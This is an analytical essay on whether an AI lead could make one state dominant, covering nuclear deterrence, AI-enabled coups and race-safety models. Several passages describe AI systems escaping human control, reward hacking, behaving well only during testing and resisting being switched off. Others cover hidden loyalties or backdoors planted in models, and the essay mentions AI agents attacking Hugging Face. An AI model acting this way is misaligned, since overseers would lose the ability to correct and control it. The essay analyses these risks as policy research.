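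Bostrom thought a singleton could arise if one state gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop others from catching up. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applies Mearsheimer's theory to AI. In that theory, great powers seek as much power as they can because nobody else will protect them. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the claim that superintelligence could take the world from anarchy to hierarchy. Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, but if Mearsheimer is right, the state that got it first would use it for itself. Mearsheimer did not expect any state to rule the world unless it gained clear nuclear superiority, because armies cannot easily cross oceans to conquer other great powers.

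Rendall and his co-authors describe a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the present pace, a lead of six to twelve months would equal five to ten years of today's progress. That would be a big military advantage, but it would not let the leader rule over others. The US government estimated that the Soviet Union was about that far behind in microelectronics in 1985, when it was still a superpower.

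So the lead would have to grow, and several things work against that. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the chips, and some writers think spying could make any advantage short-lived. The leader also has to build what its AI designs. In his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines an AI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of details that engineers, companies and generals disagree about.

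These obstacles would matter less if AI could run factories that built more factories. But even rapid industrial growth would probably take years, and China would have nuclear weapons throughout. The United States could rule China only if it found a way around those weapons.

### Can an AI leader disarm a nuclear rival?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two kinds of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might be able to wreck a rival's power grid by hacking but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear them.

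Fearon expects at most the first kind. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a great-power ally. He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

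To escape this, a state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one that survived. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them together. If a strike needed 1,000 steps to work, each with a 99.9 per cent chance, it would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. A real plan would have back-ups to improve the odds, but Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could say what the odds were.

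The other side would also take countermeasures. It could build decoys or print secret codes on paper, where hackers can't reach them. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested hiding missile submarines in lakes such as Baikal, far from any enemy navy. Even against a perfect missile defence, a state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues the opposite. Pimpale says disarming strikes have always been possible in principle but too expensive, and that AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leading power could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller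 warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Pimpale thinks governments have been willing to start wars on that scale.

Pimpale's own figures do not quite support a tenfold saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, making and launching the products accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration for the rest. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, the companies' total costs would fall two- or threefold. Pimpale expects AI to make production and parts cheaper too, but he gives no estimate of how much. His missile-defence example assumes an even larger, hundredfold fall, with the price of an interceptor dropping from $10 million to $100,000 against a $1 million missile. A tenfold fall would only make the two equally expensive.

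The leader would also need far more interceptors than there are missiles, because most interceptors in orbit would be over the wrong part of the planet when a missile took off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, puts the number needed to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 at more than 1,600. At $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million.

Fearon's argument is weaker on timing. As *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out, American shipyards began the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI found a new way to track submarines every year, no navy could redesign its fleet fast enough. Decoys and paper codes are quicker to produce, but so are bombs hidden in a rival's cities, which would be much more dangerous. Fearon also sets superintelligence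 aside because nobody can yet conceive of it, but Rendall and his colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

The forum post's author thinks nuclear deterrence mainly gives a state time, and that the state needs good AI of its own to use that time. He expects the United States to be unable to disarm China because China can use AI to improve its forces. He thinks Russia, which has almost no AI industry, might eventually collapse under the economic pressure, and that smaller nuclear states would be even easier to overpower. These are one person's guesses, but the reasoning is sound. It implies that an AI lead threatens the nuclear balance much less when the rival is close behind.

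*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) considers what would happen if nuclear deterrence survives AGI and if it fails. If deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, because its rivals' nuclear weapons will deter it from invading them. But it could win proxy wars much more easily, and would probably fight more of them. This would resemble the years after 1991, when there were no wars between great powers but frequent wars against weak states. The United States could have a monopoly on advanced AI while it and China could still destroy each other with nuclear weapons. China would then have less to fear from American AI, and the United States less to gain from it, than Amodei's talk of swordsmen and Marines suggests.

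If AI could overcome deterrence, the most dangerous time would be just before it did. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened governments to give more people the authority to launch, or to build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. A desperate state might threaten to blow up its own stockpile and darken the world's skies. Each measure would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Pimpale expects rivals to react similarly before the leader has finished building anything, and Karl Mueller argues in the RAND volume that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Fearon concedes that AI could also set off dangerous arms racing. These writers disagree about whether the monopoly would work, but they largely agree that trying to get one is risky.

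Arms control might reduce that risk. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences partly because both expected such systems to start an expensive race. Pimpale doubts the leader would agree to a similar treaty on AI-built weapons, arguing that only the lagging side would gain. But the leader would gain too if the treaty kept its rival from putting nuclear weapons on a hair trigger.

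### Who would restrain the leader?

Amodei's case for American leadership relies on the leader being a democracy. Elections and courts help restrain a democratic government, but any ruler also needs people who will carry out orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Gorbachev, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

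Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government and army later relied on. Or a small group could keep the most powerful models to itself and use them to plan a takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which a hacker or a single engineer plants a backdoor in a superintelligent system. A democracy could therefore win the AI race and soon afterwards stop being a democracy.

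The danger is not immediate, because it would require AI systems that could do most of the work of an army and a bureaucracy. A government could reduce it by keeping people in important jobs. Davidson and his co-authors also propose auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest models. Such checks would be easier to introduce before anybody had the power to abolish them.

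Allied governments have seen some of these domestic checks tested. Segal describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time. The dispute gives allies some reassurance, because an American company could publicly refuse its own military, which would be very hard for a Chinese company, but they also saw the American government punish Anthropic.

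Segal warns that politicising relations with AI companies could make foreign partners mistrust American technology. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe. They report that in early 2025 its Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff. This record, along with the tariffs and the pressure on Denmark over Greenland, gives allies reason to doubt that the United States would use a much larger lead gently. Allies still buy American chips and models, largely because they have no equally good alternative outside China.

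It would probably be worse if the leading power were authoritarian. In China the Communist Party already directs the technology companies, and no independent court or free election could remove a leader who misused AI. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and his colleagues call this fear reasonable, though they think an American monopoly could produce a dictator too. The forum post adds that an authoritarian government would care less about its own casualties and might therefore attack with a smaller lead. It also argues that automation could make any government care less about casualties, since a state that no longer needs its citizens as workers and soldiers has less reason to protect them.

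These are good reasons to prefer an American singleton to a Chinese one, but weaker reasons to prefer one AI power to two. If a democracy had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its checks on power, the chance over fifty years would be about 40 per cent, and a singleton might make the loss permanent. With two powers, citizens of a failed democracy could still look to the other power as a model, though a poor one if it were already a dictatorship. Amodei would answer that parity is unlikely to last and that China would come out ahead. If he is right, the choice is between an American lead and a Chinese one.

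### If no government is in control

Polarity theory counts states, so it does not account for an AI system that stops obeying one. Rendall and his colleagues write that a superintelligence that escaped human control might become the ruler of the world. It could do so without hating people. Developers reward AI systems for behaviour that looks right, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended, or to behave well only during testing. If its aims differed from its developers' aims, it would have reason to resist being switched off. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

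In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of whether one leader with time to spare would be more careful than two wary rivals. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. If it is not safe, everybody gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them, so at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

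Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The follower would then get almost *s* − Δ, whereas it would get (1 − *e*)*s* by letting the leader win. It prefers to let the leader win as long as *es* is no more than Δ. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is whatever remains:

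| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

An advantage of 0.5 means the leader is ahead by half the ground it would lose by taking full precautions. The top row supports Amodei, because two equal rivals keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until neither takes any. But halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, since only the ratio of lead to enmity matters. If export controls doubled both the American lead and the enmity between the two countries, they would not improve safety.

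The model also counts each team separately, even when several are in the same country. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, and abilities are spread evenly from 0 to μ, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), again up to 1. With μ = 1, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) would choose 0.5, and three American companies with half that enmity would choose only a little more, about 0.67. To get the full benefit of a lead, Washington would have to restrain its own companies, as Amodei wants.

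A later model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), helps to explain why fear of a disaster may not slow a race. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike works, *I* its cost, *D* the damage if it fails, and *V* the prize. Striking is worthwhile only if

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

With π = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize would have to exceed 26, and this threshold rises as weapons become more destructive.

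Now let π be the chance that a powerful AI turns out to be safe. A state that holds back faces the same expected damage as one that races, because its rival goes ahead and may cause the disaster anyway, so the damage drops out of the comparison. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the bar falls to *I*/π, or 1.25. For a prize of 10, racing is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, but waiting is worth −20. Both states therefore race even though each expects the race to leave it worse off, a trap the paper's subtitle calls "the Suicide Region".

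A state that is years ahead can avoid being trapped in a race, because it can pause without letting its rival win. Two equal states could also avoid it if each could verify that the other had stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The trap is worst when the loser gets nothing, but if Fearon is right, a loser with nuclear weapons keeps its territory and government. If keeping them were worth 5, racing would make sense only if the prize exceeded 6.25. A nuclear deterrent that both sides trust would therefore give them less reason to cut corners on AI.

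Both models assume that governments understand the danger. A government that thinks the risk is science fiction will take no more care with a two-year lead than with a two-month one. Some of the most serious warning signs so far have come from the leading country, the United States. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, when the United States was already ahead of China.
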